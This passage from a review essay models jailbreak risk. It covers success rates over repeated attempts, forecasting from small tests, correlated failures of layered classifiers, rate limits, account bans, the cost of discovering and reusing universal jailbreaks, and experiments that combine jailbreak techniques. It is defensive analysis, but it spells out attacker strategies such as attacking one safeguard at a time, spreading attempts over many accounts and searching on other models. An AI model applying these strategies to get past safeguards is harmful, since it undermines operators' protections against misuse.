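Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the crossover. Biroli writes the success probability of a request as p = e^(−E), where E is a barrier that the attack has to overcome, and gives E a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. This makes p approximately log-normal. After N attempts, most of the surviving requests have a p below about 1/N, which means a barrier above log N. For large N, the share of a normal distribution above that point falls roughly as

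exp(−(log N − m)² / 2s²)

A power law plotted on logarithmic scales is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent. Here the steepness is roughly (log N − m)/s², which keeps growing slowly as N increases. The full calculation adds corrections but leads to the same slow growth. The steepness of a Beta curve also rises at first, but then settles at α.

Biroli's measurements favour the log-normal shape. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, with no sign of settling. With a stricter grader, the exponent was lower but also rose steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65.

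Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the test set. With a finite number of requests, the average failure rate is a sum of exponentials, one for each request, and the hardest request's term falls most slowly. Once N is much larger than 1/p for that request, it accounts for nearly all the remaining failure, and the curve becomes a plain exponential whatever the underlying distribution. Biroli checked this with random subsets of 400 requests, and larger subsets followed the predicted curve for longer before turning exponential.

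This is convincing for Biroli's own data, but it doesn't settle how to explain what Halder and colleagues saw. Biroli mostly made small random changes to the model's input, whereas Halder and colleagues used text optimised to overcome refusal, which might give every request a true minimum chance of success. Testing more requests under that kind of attack could distinguish the two explanations. The crossover would move to larger N if a small test set caused it, but would stay roughly where it was if a true minimum did. A grader that mislabels some safe replies as harmful can also create an apparent minimum.

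### New variations and repeated samples

An attacker can retry in two ways: change the wording, or send the same wording again and hope for a different reply. Let N now be the number of variations of a request and M the number of replies sampled from each. Write p(b, a) for the chance that one reply to variation a of request b is harmful. All M replies to that variation are safe with probability (1 − p(b, a))^M. Averaging over the possible variations gives the chance that a randomly chosen variation of request b fails completely, and raising that average to the power N gives the chance that N independent variations all fail. The final step is to average over requests and subtract from 1. In Biroli's formula,

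ASR(N, M) = 1 − average over b of [average over a of (1 − p(b, a))^M]^N

When M is 1, the inner average reduces to 1 minus the request's average p, and the formula becomes the ordinary retry formula averaged over requests.

The probability that repeated attempts succeed depends on how they are divided among variations of a request, as well as on the average p. If one variation in ten produces a harmful reply half the time and the other nine never do, the average p is 5%. An attacker who tries 100 different variations once each then has a 99% chance of success. The chance falls to 65% with ten replies to each of ten variations, and to 10% with 100 replies to a single variation, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a variation that never works.

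For the same total number of replies, repeating one variation can never beat drawing new ones on average, again because of Jensen's inequality. The loss from repeating grows with the differences between variations. It is small while M × p(b, a) stays well below 1 for every variation, because (1 − p(b, a))^M is then close to 1 − M × p(b, a), and the result depends only on the total number of replies, N × M.

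Over 500 attempts on three text models, Hughes and colleagues got success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high by varying the prompt as by repeating it unchanged. When they resent successful text prompts at a normal level of randomness, the replies were harmful only about 30% of the time on average. A defender who replays a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal therefore can't conclude that it no longer works.

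### When attempts depend on one another

A more general formula needs no assumption of independence. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If attempts are positively correlated, each failure makes further failures more likely, so the later terms shrink. At the extreme, a model that always chooses its most likely next token gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. If the first attempt fails, every repeat also fails, so the success rate after 100 attempts is the same as after one.

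Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this fault in their own experiment. One set of tests sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model whose randomness they had turned off, so the replies differed only because of small numerical irregularities in the computation. Reading the replies didn't reveal the problem, because each was a genuine answer from the model. They fixed it by turning the randomness back on and rerunning all the tests. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. After the fix, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in the main tests. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, since a filter that blocks everything also returns the same message every time.

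Dependence between attempts can also work in the defender's favour. On Gemma 2 9B, *Depth, Not Breadth* compared a separate classifier with a defence in which the model judges the request as part of writing its reply. The self-judging defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier 95.6%. Yet over 100 attempts per request, the self-judging defence failed on 12 of 100 requests and the classifier on 10. If each attempt had independently had a 4.4% chance of getting past the classifier, about 99 of the 100 requests would have got through at least once.

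This is probably because the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing. The self-judging model writes a new verdict each time, and eventually one wrongly lets the prompt through. The paper therefore recommends screening requests in a separate step that gives the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt, though it didn't measure how much delay or over-refusal this would add. Such a step only stops attackers from gaining new chances by resending the same prompt, and an attacker who changes the prompt may still get a different verdict.

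An attacker who learns from failures creates the opposite kind of dependence. If p is 1% for the first 50 attempts and the attacker then finds an approach that raises it to 2%, the chance of success after 100 attempts is 78% instead of 63%. None of the curves above covers an attack that revises each prompt based on earlier replies. The operator can also lower later probabilities, for example by suspending the account.

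### Forecasting risk from a small test

A developer usually can't try every request thousands of times before releasing a model. The simplest forecast estimates p for each request as the share of attempts that succeeded in a small test, then puts that estimate into the retry formula. This method fails on hard requests, because if none of 100 attempts succeeds, the estimated p is zero and so is the forecast probability of success after any number of retries. Yet a request with a p of 1% would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time.

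Feng and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the success counts of all the requests together, so that 100 failures count as evidence for a low p but not for a p of zero. They then start from the failure rate they measured after n attempts and extend it to a larger number N:

failure rate at N ≈ failure rate at n × (n/N)^α

Predictions of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. The simple method was off by an average of 12.04 points.

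Forecasts of how long a defence will last are more sensitive to errors in α. Suppose 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and α is estimated at 0.5. The formula predicts that about 13% will be unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and that an attacker will need 6,400 attempts per request to reach a 95% success rate. If the true α is 0.4, the share unbroken after 1,000 attempts rises only to 16%, but the number of attempts needed for 95% almost triples, to about 18,000. If it is 0.6, the number needed is 3,200. Feng and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in three cases and came within 20% of the true value, but they were extrapolating from 200 attempts to fewer than 500.

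Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales is a common alternative. Hughes and colleagues used their formula to predict success rates at 10,000 attempts (7,200 for images and audio) from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to such fits on statistical grounds. The points on the line come from the same set of attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The start of the curve may also reflect mainly the easy requests. Suppose the true failure rate after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2, where the second term represents a small group of hard requests. A straight line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a failure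 rate of 0.4% at 1,000, but the true rate is 2.6%. Some of the straight-line forecasts that Kazdan and colleagues tested predicted success rates above 100%. That can't happen with the formula from Hughes and colleagues, but the other objections apply to it too.

Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution to the counts, but they change how the tester allocates attempts. Each new attempt goes to the request with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. Knowing whether an easy request has a p of 25% or 75% doesn't help with forecasting, because an attack will usually succeed within a few attempts either way. Their calculation of the ideal allocation implies that, for a forecast at 1,000 attempts, it is most useful to test requests with a p of around one in 2,000. The allocation method helped in some simulations, but on real data they couldn't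 clearly separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

The choice of distribution starts to matter when extrapolating a hundredfold. Biroli fitted the log-normal model to 100 variations of each request and predicted failure rates at up to 10,000 variations. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while a Beta fit was wrong by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the forecast required a lot of sampling. Biroli had sampled 300 replies to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, three times as many as in the longest attack predicted.

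A tenfold extrapolation from a careful test therefore seems reasonable if the attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt. Much longer extrapolations are guesses about requests that the test never broke. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 attempts per request to check their forecasts against, so they couldn't measure a p below one in 10,000, and they note that leading developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. The fitted α also describes only one combination of requests, attack, model and grader. When the developer updates the model or attackers find a better technique, the old α may no longer apply, and someone has to run the test again.

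## How layers, rate limits and account bans change an attacker's cost

The formulas for repeated attempts start from p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An operator can lower p by adding safeguards that an attack has to get past. It can also make attempts slower or harder to repeat, without changing p, by limiting how many requests an account can send and closing accounts that keep breaking the rules. The attack success rate doesn't reflect these limits and bans because it leaves out effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the metric counts a success on the first query the same as one that used up the attacker's whole budget.

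### The product rule

Safety engineers relied on defence in depth long before chatbots existed. Fire protection in nuclear power plants, for example, aims to prevent fires, detect and put out any that start, and keep the plant able to shut down safely. The Swiss cheese model, which Sharma and colleagues apply to their safeguards, comes from the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on the model's use in medicine, describes the holes in the defences as opening and closing at random, and attributes accidents to chance rather than deliberate action.

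If the barriers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. Take a hosted model with an input classifier and an output classifier. Suppose that, for some kind of attack, the model gives a harmful answer on 10% of attempts and each classifier misses 5% of what it should catch. One attempt then gets past all three with probability

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 0.025%

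With a 0.025% chance of success per attempt, the attacker needs 4,000 attempts on average, though half of all attackers would succeed within about 2,800. Without the classifiers, the average would be ten.

When the barriers don't fail independently, the last 5% has to be replaced by the output classifier's miss rate on attempts that have already got past the model's refusals and the input classifier. If it misses half of those, the chance of success is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.25%, and the average falls to 400 attempts. The output classifier may still miss only 5% of harmful replies overall, so a developer who tested the two classifiers separately wouldn't notice the difference.

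Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that two safeguards both fail on the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the classifiers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss rates are 5%, the first term is 0.25% and the second is 4.75% times ρ. A ρ of only 0.05 almost doubles the joint miss rate, to 0.49%, and cuts the average number of attempts to about 2,050. The 400-attempt case corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47. At a ρ of 1, the second classifier catches nothing that the first one missed, and the attacker needs an average of 200 attempts. Correlation matters more as classifiers improve, because the product p₁p₂ shrinks faster than the second term.

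### Why layers fail together

Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to have the same gaps. If both use the same base model, they also share that model's gaps in understanding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of two classifiers that can't interpret Telugu typed in Latin letters. A message written this way that gets past the first will get past the second too, so multiplying miss rates measured in English won't predict how often such messages get past both.

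Safeguards that have nothing in common can also fail together, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each of two classifiers misses 9% of one half of requests and 1% of the other half, and their errors on any given request are independent. Each misses 5% overall. Both miss 0.81% of the harder half and 0.01% of the easier half, which averages 0.41% rather than the 0.25% given by 5% of 5%. The attacker then needs about 2,400 attempts on average.

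Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such overlaps on 560 dangerous actions proposed by AI agents, such as harmful commands. The safeguards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and language models acting as judges. The rules failed to block 13.4% of the actions, and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that the product rule predicts. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the rule predicts 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%. The second judge missed about half of what the first had missed, as in the 400-attempt case. Judges from different companies were not clearly more independent of one another than judges from the same company.

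Text-matching rules missed 53% of cloud-computing and other cases they weren't written for, so operators shouldn't necessarily add them everywhere. An extra pack of rules cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any three of the judges had all let through. A safeguard's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the others. Depending on the method, Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to the difficulty of the cases, so it's unclear how much came from similarities between the judges. The test also didn't include anyone adapting the actions to get past the safeguards.

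Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight models, using attackers that adapted to each defence. The safeguards included a likelihood filter, two probes and a separate guard model. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model and measured how often both runs succeeded on the same request. On Vicuna 7B, no pair of safeguards both failed on the same request clearly more often than that. Differences in how difficult the requests were accounted for 71% of the correlation between failures in pairs without the guard model. This is evidence against assuming that a shared mechanism explains every shared failure, but it isn't evidence that safeguards fail independently.

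Their results also show why a developer has to attack the assembled system. With the guard model removed, six safeguards remained. When these were attacked separately, all six failed on 47% of requests, and the strongest failed on 65%. Combining them should therefore have cut the attacker's success rate by 18 percentage points from that of the strongest alone. An attack on all six together succeeded on 57% of requests, a cut of only 8 points. Attacks optimised against different safeguards are different inputs, so separate tests don't supply the joint failure rate that the formula needs.

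More layers also mean more chances to block a harmless request. If two classifiers each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests and their mistakes never overlap, together they block 1%. A positive correlation between their mistakes lowers that total, because both then block many of the same requests. When a safeguard changes the prompt that later ones receive, the system can also refuse requests that would get through each safeguard separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts. When they tested each safeguard separately, 60 prompts were refused at least once, but the assembled system refused 83.

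Layers are more likely to miss different attacks if they have different training data and also use different information, as probes, output classifiers and log review do. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full report on its July test, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend combining independent text filters with monitors of the model's reasoning and activations. They expect activation monitors to be harder to bypass in many cases. These measures don't guarantee a low correlation between the layers' failures, so developers still have to measure it.

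### What a blocked attacker learns

The figure of 4,000 attempts assumes that the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt worked. This makes the attack harder, because the attacker can't tell when they have got past one layer. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) showed that if a service reveals which safeguard blocked a request, an attacker can work on one layer at a time.

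In the best case for the attacker, progress against one layer never undoes progress against another, so the expected numbers of attempts add up instead of multiplying. Getting past the model takes ten attempts on average and getting past each of the two classifiers takes 20, so the total is 50 rather than 4,000. Real attacks will usually need more than 50, since wording that helps against one safeguard may trigger another. But much of the protection can still depend on keeping the layers' separate verdicts hidden.

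An operator can hide which layer blocked a request by returning the same message for every block and avoiding differences in timing. This also makes it harder for honest users to work out what was wrong with a request and correct it. Anthropic does tell Fable users when its checks have passed their conversation to another model. Professional testers should get fuller information, as the UK AI Security Institute did for GPT-5.6, because it helps them find weaknesses sooner.

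### Rate limits

Suppose the operator allows each account 100 attempts a day and the attacker has one account. If the classifiers fail independently, the attacker needs 4,000 attempts, which take 40 days. If the output classifier misses half of what the input classifier missed, the attacker needs only 400, which take four days. The same rate limit therefore delays the attacker less when the classifiers tend to miss the same attacks.

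A rate limit doesn't change the odds of any single attempt, so a patient attacker has the same chance of success after 4,000 attempts as a fast one. The delay helps if the operator uses the time, for instance to review logs, close the account or fix the weakness. An attacker can also shorten the delay by using several accounts. Ten accounts would cut the 40 days to four, and the four days to less than ten hours. *Chatter Attack* (2026), which studied attempts to overload a service rather than jailbreaks, found that spreading requests over several accounts undid much of the effect of throttling each one.

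A limit of 100 requests a day would also make the service useless to many paying customers. A company that runs a help desk on a hosted model may send thousands of requests an hour. An operator could instead limit only the requests that its classifiers block. In the worked example, the input classifier alone blocks 95% of attempts. With a limit of ten blocked requests a day, 4,000 attempts from one account would take more than a year, and 400 would take more than a month. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, a customer who sends 1,000 of them a day would have about one blocked and would almost never reach the limit.

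Rate limits are one of several things that restrict how many queries an attacker can make. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a paper about people who train a copy of a model on its answers, lists usage quotas, behavioural fingerprinting and monitoring for coordinated activity, as well as the attacker's budget and ability to evade those defences. No published measurement shows how much the rate limits on a leading hosted model slow down jailbreak attempts.

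### Account bans

A ban limits the number of attempts an account can make at all. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt closes the account. Each attempt then has one of three outcomes. It succeeds with probability s, it fails and closes the account with probability (1 − s)d, or it fails and leaves the account open with probability (1 − s)(1 − d). If the account stays open, the attacker is back at the start. The chance P of succeeding before the account closes therefore satisfies

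P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

which gives

P = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

When s is small, the attacker needs about d/s accounts on average. If s is 0.1% and d is 20%, P is about 0.5% and the attacker needs about 200 accounts. With the same d, the attacker in the worked example needs about 800 accounts if the classifiers are independent, and about 80 if the output classifier misses half of what the input classifier missed.

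Bans don't change the total number of attempts needed, which is still 1/s on average. They spread those attempts over more accounts, each of which lasts for about five attempts when d is 20%. How much protection this gives depends on what a new account costs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for attacks on websites that rank models by users' votes, and it carries over directly:

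total cost = one-off cost + (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action)

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, a new account costs $5, and an account is banned after five attempts on average. If s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once. Those attempts cost $20, but the 200 accounts they require cost $1,000. If accounts are free and take a minute each to open, the bans add a little over three hours of work.

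The calculation assumes that s and d stay the same from one account to the next. An operator that recognises the same person behind several accounts can close them together, which raises d. An attacker can raise s by learning from failures, or lower d by finding out what draws attention.

Bans can still help after an attempt has succeeded, because serious misuse takes many exchanges. If the operator has a 5% chance of closing the account at each exchange, only 8% of accounts survive 50 exchanges, compared with 61% if the chance is 1%.

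The most important number in these calculations is the chance that a failed jailbreak attempt leads to a ban. No developer has published it, so the 20% used here is only an illustration. Nor has any published how long a ban takes or how many banned users return with new accounts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate the time that account bans add to an attack. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.) Testers who attack the model keep their accounts, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer adds a time penalty each time the system would have banned them. To work out how large the penalty should be, a separate team tries to get round the identity checks. If replacing an account takes half a day, for example,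 replacing 200 accounts adds about 100 days.

The developer then compares the total with how long people are likely to persist. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with less than $30,000 to spend. Such a person may give up if getting past the safeguards takes more time than the model's help would save, so safeguards can prevent misuse without being unbreakable. A well-funded group could regard 100 days as a minor obstacle. However, the developer in their example is hypothetical, and they report no data from real bans.

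### Identity checks and false bans

An operator can only ban a person if it can recognise that person again. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which studies attackers who spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking requests, assumes that the operator can link them to a stable identifier such as an account. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to get. Clymer and colleagues include government-backed login in their example, partly because a banned user who tries to sign up again is then likely to attract suspicion.

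These checks also burden innocent users who don't have the right documents or have good reasons not to link their name to their questions. Attackers may buy or borrow verified accounts, and then the check raises the price of an account but doesn't identify the person using it.

Automatic bans also close the accounts of honest users, who vastly outnumber attackers and send far more requests. An honest person might send 20 requests a day to a service whose classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If each flag had a 20% chance of closing the account, that person would have a 77% chance of losing it within a year. A d of 20%, which forces an attacker to buy 200 accounts, would therefore drive away most regular customers.

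Requiring several flags before closing an account greatly reduces wrongful bans. If an account closes only after three flags in one day, and false flags are independent, about one such user in 2,400 would lose an account in a year. But false flags aren't independent, because they depend on what people work on. A toxicologist might have 5% of requests flagged. At 20 requests a day, the chance of at least three flags is about 8% each day, and almost 80% over 20 working days. Assuming that false flags are independent is the same error as multiplying the miss rates of two similar classifiers.

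Operators can reduce the harm by starting with mild penalties. In Clymer and colleagues' example, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, and further ones lead to a warning and then a ban. A person reviews the most serious cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities. Trusted access programmes like OpenAI's can also distinguish a vetted toxicologist from a stranger who asks the same questions. There is no published rate of false bans for jailbreaking on any leading service, so outsiders can't judge whether operators have set their thresholds well.

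### Finding an attack and reusing it

With a universal jailbreak, the attacker no longer has to start again for every harmful answer. Suppose that finding one takes 4,000 attempts and that it then works on 75% of requests, which is FAR.AI's threshold. Each further answer takes 1.33 attempts on average, so 100 answers take about 4,130 attempts in total. Multiplying 4,000 attempts by 100 answers would give 400,000, almost a hundred times too many.

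If D is the one-off cost of finding the attack and u is the cost of each answer after that, then n answers cost

D + n × u

and the average cost per answer is D/n + u. As n grows, the average approaches u, however expensive the discovery was. If the finder shares or sells the attack, D is also spread over everyone who uses it. Clymer and colleagues build the low cost of use into their definition, under which software, or a person with almost no effort, can apply a universal jailbreak to any question.

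The average success rate per attempt is therefore a misleading measure of a service's security. It mostly reflects failed attempts by attackers who are still searching for a jailbreak. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, success on one request makes success on the next far more likely, so the average over past attempts is no longer a useful predictor of future success.

Timm and colleagues estimate discovery cost directly. Their imaginary attacker takes candidate attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The survivors get a full test on 103 requests, enough to be fairly confident that an attack really clears the 75% threshold. The expected cost is roughly

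price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

Suppose 5% of candidates pass the first test and one in 200 is universal. Each candidate takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts, so the search takes about 2,550 attempts and costs $255 at ten cents each. The full formula gives a higher cost if the working attacks are minor variants of one idea, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

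The formula has no term for bans or rate limits. If 20% of attempts in that search led to a ban, the attacker would go through about 500 accounts. At $5 each, those accounts would cost about ten times as much as the attempts themselves. The formula can therefore underestimate the discovery cost for a service that enforces its rules strictly. It also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

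An attacker can search for a jailbreak on a different model, where the target's operator can't see the failed attempts. Jailbreaks don't always carry over between models, but when one does, rate limits and bans on the target affect only the final checks and the use of the attack.

### How patching shortens an attack's life

Holes in the Swiss cheese model may close by themselves, but a universal jailbreak is a hole that stays open until somebody fixes it. The longer the fix takes, the more answers the attacker gets for the effort of finding it.

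The attacker in the earlier example makes 100 attempts a day and finds a universal jailbreak after 4,000. If the developer blocks it 30 days later, the attacker has made 3,000 more attempts and obtained about 2,250 harmful answers, which is about three attempts per answer including the search. If the developer blocks it after one day, the same 4,000-attempt search has led to only 75 answers, at about 55 attempts each.

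Fast patching works best when jailbreaks are hard to find. Suppose an attacker starts a new search as soon as each jailbreak is patched. If a search takes 40 days, the attacker has a working jailbreak 43% of the time when patches take 30 days, and 2% of the time when they take one day. If the defence's layers tend to fail against the same attacks, and a search takes only four days as a result, those shares rise to 88% and 20%, so fast patching can't fully make up for this weakness.

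A developer can start patching an attack only when it learns of it, which may be long after the attack was discovered. It may learn of an attack posted on a public forum within hours, while one that a single person uses sparingly could go unnoticed for months. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when the price falls enough for a novice to afford them. It adds these, and any that its output classifiers detect, to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. There are no comparable public figures for how long universal jailbreaks last on real services.

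A patch must also block more than the exact text of an attack. Timm and colleagues adapted most public attacks before testing them, because they expected that developers had blocked the widely shared versions but that the underlying technique still worked. If a patch leaves a close variant that takes a tenth of the original effort to find, the attacker in the example is back after four days instead of 40. A broader patch lasts longer but is more likely to block harmless requests, and a developer who has to release it within a day has little time to check for this.

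## Experiments that combine known techniques

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues compared single jailbreak techniques with combinations of them on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tried each of 30 methods once on each of 32 harmful requests, with the models' randomness turned off. They took or adapted the requests from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used on their own models. Some methods used one simple idea, such as an encoding or a rule about the form of the answer, and three others combined several such ideas in one input. They labelled every reply by hand because many were encoded or garbled.

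The three combinations, from smallest to largest, succeeded on 56%, 69% and 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and on 66%, 84% and 81% of those to Claude v1.3. Adding ingredients therefore helped on GPT-4, but on Claude the largest combination did slightly worse than the middle one. The encoding, one of their ingredients, succeeded on 34% and 38% by itself. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The role-play template that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 was itself a combination, so some template attacks are also combined attacks.

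To check that their methods didn't just suit those 32 requests, Wei and colleagues tried the top three methods on 317 more, which GPT-4 had written and the researchers didn't look at until they had collected the data. The best combination reached 93% on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude. Developers have since replaced these models, but the experiment is still useful because it tested the same techniques alone and together.

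### Synergy or just more chances

The smallest combination used three techniques that Wei and colleagues also tested separately. Two set rules for the answer, and the third was an encoding.

| | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First rule about the answer | 22% | 0% |
| Second rule about the answer | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
| All three in one input | 56% | 66% |
| At least one of three separate tries, if independent | 61% | 48% |
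| At least one of three separate tries, possible range | 34–81% | 38–53% |

On GPT-4, 56% looks impressive next to 34%, the best score of any single part. But an attacker who knows three techniques can also send three separate inputs. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66) ≈ 61%

By this measure, combining the techniques on GPT-4 was no better than trying them in turn, except that it took one attempt instead of three, which matters on a service that closes accounts after suspicious requests. On Claude, the same calculation gives 1 − (1.00 × 0.84 × 0.62), or about 48%, and the combination was clearly better, at 66%.

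The three techniques probably don't succeed independently, because some requests are easier than others. If they all succeed on the same easy requests, trying them in turn on GPT-4 works no more often than the best one alone, which succeeds 34% of the time. If they never succeed on the same request, their rates add up to 81%. The combination's 56% lies between these limits, so the GPT-4 result could reflect synergy, no interaction, or interference between the techniques.

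In the larger test, the top three methods tended to fail on the same requests. They failed on 7%, 14% and 14% of the 317 requests to GPT-4. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on 0.14% of requests, which is less than one request. They failed together on 4%, or about 13 requests. If the three simple techniques overlapped in the same way, trying them separately would have succeeded on fewer than 61% of requests, so the combination may have had some synergy on GPT-4 after all.

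For Claude, the conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that the techniques succeed independently. One technique never worked, and the other two worked on 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, so trying each technique separately could have succeeded on at most 17. The combination succeeded on 21. It therefore worked on at least four requests where every technique failed alone, which is synergy in the strict sense. Four is a small number, and a couple of labelling errors could reduce it. The technique that never worked alone may have contributed, but the researchers didn't test the combination without it.

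Such gains seem to be the exception. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve simple techniques on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek, and only a small fraction of the pairs did better than their component techniques.

### One and five of seven categories

Shida and colleagues make a stronger claim about a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025. They report that the success rate rose from 14.3% with a framing device alone to 71.4% when they added an expert persona and an extra task for the model to do alongside the request.

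Those percentages are one and five out of seven categories of harm. The researchers prepared ten prompts for each category, but they compared attacks by the number of categories in which each succeeded. They don't say how many of the ten prompts had to work for a category to count, or how many times they tried each one. The framing device and the extra task together also succeeded in five categories, so adding the persona to that pair did not raise the count. The persona succeeded in two categories with the framing device and in three with the extra task.

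Seven categories are too few to support a strong conclusion. If the one category in which the framing device worked was also among the five, then four categories changed between the two tests, all in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Results for all 70 prompts would have been much more informative.

The study also can't establish synergy, because it gives no results for the persona alone or the extra task alone. The extra task might have succeeded without the persona in the three categories where the two worked together. If so, the extra task and the framing device, tried separately, could have covered four categories between them, and synergy would be needed to explain only one.

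It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b did about as well against known jailbreaks as o4-mini, then one of the company's hosted models. But both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini on tests of the instruction hierarchy.

### Was the model overloaded?

Shida and colleagues attribute their result to overload. In their account, a model has limited capacity for reasoning, and each added element uses up some of it until too little remains to judge whether the request is safe.

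Three elements did not work better than two, although they should have if every element adds to the load. Perhaps two elements had already used up the model's capacity, but then it's unclear why two categories still resisted the attack. A weaker model should also be easier to overload, yet Wei and colleagues found that the combinations that worked so well on GPT-4 did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is only weak evidence against overload, because those combinations included an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read.

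Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether jailbreaks succeed because models reason too little about safety. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applied 35 known jailbreaks to each of 60 harmful requests and scored OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on the worst tenth of their replies. The scores improved almost steadily as the models used more computation to answer. That fits the idea that safety judgements need reasoning, but not the claim by Shida and colleagues that extra reasoning can't make up for the load. But Ri and colleagues could often predict whether gpt-oss-20b would refuse before the model had written any reasoning. If the decision comes that early, a shortage of reasoning afterwards can't be the main cause.

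Two simpler explanations fit the data as well as overload does. One is mismatched generalisation. The other is that the framing device and the extra task gave the model a harmless-looking job that it could complete only by writing the harmful text. If so, the content of the extra task should matter, whereas under the overload explanation any equally difficult task should work. The study does not report adding an unrelated task of the same difficulty or running the same prompts at gpt-oss-20b's different levels of reasoning effort, either of which would help to distinguish these explanations.

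The explanation affects what a developer should do. Shida and colleagues suggest measuring how complex an input is and giving unusually complex ones an extra check. If overload isn't the cause, that check could miss a short prompt that combines techniques. Either way, it would slow down people who send long, intricate but harmless requests.

### Training on combined attacks

Wei and colleagues thought that combinations might be the hardest attacks to defend against, because there are so many of them. But developers can train models on combinations too, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) did so using real users' jailbreaks. Its researchers collected about 16,850 prompts from two public sets of chatbot conversations, keeping those that got harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, about six on average. Merging duplicates left about 5,700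 distinct tactics. Most of the jailbreak conversations labelled for *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also involved more than one technique, which suggests that people usually combine them.

Language models then rewrote harmful requests using two to seven tactics drawn at random, and the team paired each result with a refusal. The models rewrote harmless requests in the same way, producing prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, and the team paired these with helpful answers. With plain harmful and harmless requests added, the dataset, called WildJailbreak, had 262,000 examples. The team added different parts of it to 300,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on each mixture.

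| Safety examples in training | Success of new combined attacks | Success of human-written templates | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Plain and combined requests, harmful only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

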